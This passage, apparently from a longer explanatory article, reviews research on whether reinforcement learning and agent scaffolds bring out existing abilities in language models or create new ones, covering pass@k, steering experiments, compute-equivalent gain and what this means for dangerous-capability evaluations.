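|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 writes out its steps | New | Elicited |
| A checker finds the right answer among GPT-4's 100 chains on the Game of 24 | New | Elicited, since GPT-4 wrote the answer |
| MAKER makes a million correct moves with GPT-4.1 mini | New | New, since one long chain would almost certainly contain a mistake |

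If capability belongs to the whole system, all three gains are real, and we still have to work out what each part contributed. GPT-4.1 mini could already make each move, but it could never have solved the puzzle alone.

Training makes the question harder to answer because it changes the weights. Reasoning models now do within one call much of what scaffolds used to do from outside the model. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to do this, or they may have already done it occasionally and training made it more frequent.

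### Counting attempts with pass@k

The main test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model can solve a problem only after training, the model from before that training should keep failing no matter how many attempts it gets.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

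where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct and k is 10. A random set of ten misses both correct answers only if both are among the 90 left out, which has a probability of 90/100 × 89/99 ≈ 0.809. So pass@10 is about 19.1%, compared with 2% for a single attempt. The more obvious formula, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, gives 18.3%. It underestimates pass@k on average because the 2% is an estimate from a limited sample. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

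### Base models catch up

A base model has learned only to continue text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

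An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each on 10% of its attempts. After training, it can solve only 60 of them, but each on 70% of its attempts. Training has raised pass@1 from 8% to 42% but lowered pass@100 from 80% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off during a training run. The model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. On one year's AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They concluded that this training brings out reasoning that the base model already has. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from chains of thought written by a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

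*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one within 64 attempts. But it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were never far beyond its ability, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

### Lucky guesses, longer training and rare successes

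A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The lead was less clear on two easier sets, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

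Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses. They read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's AIME results, but they can't explain its programming results.

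Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested a limited kind of training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so if every answer is wrong, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with puzzles adapted from a Flash game about sorting robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles so that no model could have already seen solutions written in it.

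A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@128 of zero on one family of these puzzles. Zero successes in 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles would put its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000. Sun and colleagues first trained the model with partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then abruptly improved and eventually solved all of them.

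That is hard to call elicitation in any useful sense. It also differs from the training Yue and colleagues tested, because people designed the partial credit that led the model towards a solution. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed here too.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO had the best pass@1 of the methods tested but fell below the base model at 512 attempts. The paper's own method, which learns only from answers the verifier rejects, stayed ahead of the base model by a growing margin.

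When an agent can use tools, the number of steps in each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to find out who the director is, so extra attempts with one search each are little help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k, T), the chance of success in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use in each.

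They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions. Given 64 attempts with five rounds each, it solved 81 of 100 test questions of the film-director kind, compared with 77 before training. They conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. But the trained model solved only five questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, it solved 84 problems both before and after.

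Another objection is that pass@k approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success as k grows, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1,000 of 63%. That ability is usable, at a thousand times the compute, only if a reliable checker can pick out the right answer.

The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen reliability. In the invented example, if a model must succeed on at least half of its attempts, the base model solves none of the problems and the trained model solves 60%. Training that makes rare successes reliable counts as elicitation by the pass@k test, but it makes a useless model useful to anyone who can't check the answers.

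### The dispute in late 2026

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) calls the question "ill-posed" when asked in general. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model already produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each part separately. If complete solutions are already common, training mostly makes them more reliable. If the model can do the parts but rarely combines them, training may teach it a new combination. If it can't do some of the parts, it probably needs other training first.

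Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Small models learned each operation separately until they were almost perfect, and some also saw examples that mixed the two. All of them then had the same reinforcement learning on mixed problems. These are four of the results:

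| Model and earlier training | Correct per attempt, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Gemma improved although it had failed every test problem. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes apparently gave the algorithm something to reinforce. With 100 mixed examples, Qwen's success within 64 attempts rose by 30 points, so training didn't merely make existing successes more frequent. With 300, most of the gain was in reliability. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the parts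 improves the prediction, and natural problems rarely divide so neatly into parts.

The results may also conflict because training can help a model solve some problems while making it worse at others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones. Hard problems do more to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. If the base model already knows a subject well, these losses can hide the gains in an average pass@k. It has little to forget on an unfamiliar task, which would explain why studies using invented puzzles tend to find new abilities and studies using school mathematics tend not to.

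### Giving a base model a push

If a base model already has the reasoning skills, we should be able to bring them out without retraining. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour.

They sorted sentences from a reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's activations for each sentence. The types are meant to correspond to operations such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards it. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply.

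In four pairs where the reasoning model was trained only with reinforcement learning, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage on average, while affecting 5–12% of tokens. On GSM8K, steering raised a 32-billion-parameter base model from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Steering with random vectors made performance worse. For distilled models, steering recovered only 11% of the advantage, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something new.

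Some of the recovered gap may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Base models often fail to present an answer properly, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that formatting explained much more of the gain from short training than reasoning did. Venhoff and colleagues also found that steering recovered only about 20% of the gap for QwQ-32B, which had learned from examples before its reinforcement learning, so the 76% figure may not apply to models trained both ways.

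In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter base model write, and substituted the token chosen by its reinforcement-learning-trained version only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model.

The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens per answer. A tutor who supplied 250 well-chosen words during a proof might have done the hardest part of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that each replacement also changes everything the base model writes afterwards.

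The better evidence for elicitation comes from the word "Alright", which the trained model usually began with. Forcing the base model to begin the same way, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, and this increase was about 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no information about the problem, so the base model must already have been able to produce the extra solutions.

A model may have a skill in its weights and still be unable to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a steering vector from a base model's activations. The vector made a reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model seems to represent something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues may have had more success because they trained their vectors specifically to change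 the base model's output.

### Pricing a gain in training compute

Another approach avoids the definitions by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* introduced this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in 2023. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a scaffold, and an unaided model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold improved the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

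| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that searches and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on programming | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | 200 times |
| Tree of thoughts | Not enough data | 100 times |

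Most of these estimates are lower bounds, because they come from published results in which a smaller model with the method beat a larger one without it. They also come from different benchmarks, so we can't use them to rank the methods. A bigger model tends to be better at many tasks, while a scaffold may help with only one.

The figures are old, and the chain-of-thought prompt would help a current reasoning model far less. But the measure shows why the distinction between elicitation and capability can matter little in practice. Someone who needs a task done may not care whether the improvement came from a larger model or from using a smaller one better.

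### Agent scaffolds compared

Comparisons of general agent scaffolds have found much smaller differences than those seen on ARC-AGI-3. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents perform better than METR's own simpler scaffolds with the same model. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's basic loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

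*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the share of tasks a model solved by no more than eight percentage points. It had a much larger effect on token use, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports a larger effect on a test that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in a basic loop, a scaffold that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 points across scaffolds. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

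The 28-point gap overstates what planning contributed. It excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting every attempt cuts it to 14 points. The basic loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Starace switched off the models' reasoning to save money, so an outside planner may have replaced something the models normally do themselves. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

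METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones all let a model act, receive the result and continue. Scaffold design beyond that seems to add little on software tasks.

### Testing a claimed gain

These checks help to show where a scaffold's gain comes from:

- **Match the compute.** Give the plain model the same number of tokens or dollars. Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2, for example, came at 38 times the cost.
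- **Compare with repeated sampling.** Let the plain model make many independent attempts and use the same checker. On the Game of 24, this removed most of tree search's lead.
- **Remove the verifier.** If the gain disappears, as it mostly did for GPT-4's 100 chains on the Game of 24, the model could produce right answers but not recognize them.
- **Change the model.** A scaffold that helps only weak models is probably making up for a particular weakness. One that helps only strong models probably depends on an ability they already have.
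- **List what people supplied.** MAKER's designers provided the strategy and the division into single moves, and Sun and colleagues provided partial credit.

Qu adds a test that can show where the model has difficulty. The experimenter gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. If one early step makes a large difference, the model could probably carry out the solution but not find that step. The results need careful interpretation, because each supplied step also shortens the remaining problem.

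### Why it matters for dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. These tests should measure what a determined user could get from the whole system, including tools, repeated attempts and cheap further training. A test with a poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

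The value of a rare success depends on how easily the user can check it. Someone attacking a computer system can often tell at once whether an attempt worked. If each attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. A low pass@1 is then little reassurance, and pass@k at a large k is the better measure. The same success rate is much less useful when checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

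Reinforcement learning may do more than bring out what a base model already does occasionally, so an evaluator cannot safely sample the model many times and treat the result as a ceiling. In the experiments by Qu and by Sun and colleagues, Gemma failed every test problem in 64 attempts but solved about half after training, and the Qwen model went from zero in 128 attempts to a perfect score. Testing the parts of a task separately can also mislead, since some of Qu's models failed almost every test of one operation by itself but used it correctly within complete solutions.

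*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* proposed that developers leave a safety buffer for later improvements by introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. The paper found that fine-tuning for such improvements typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

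According to Starace, METR treats its measured time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, and it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did lighter work on the others. It also plans to keep comparing its scaffolds with commercial ones as new models appear.

To assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered test scores, the model's reasoning, and what OpenAI had told it about training, expected capabilities and elicitation. It extrapolated the model's time horizon aggressively over the following six months and judged that, if trends held, further development would pose a low risk from the threats it was studying. The extrapolation serves much the same purpose as a safety buffer. But METR said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's information.
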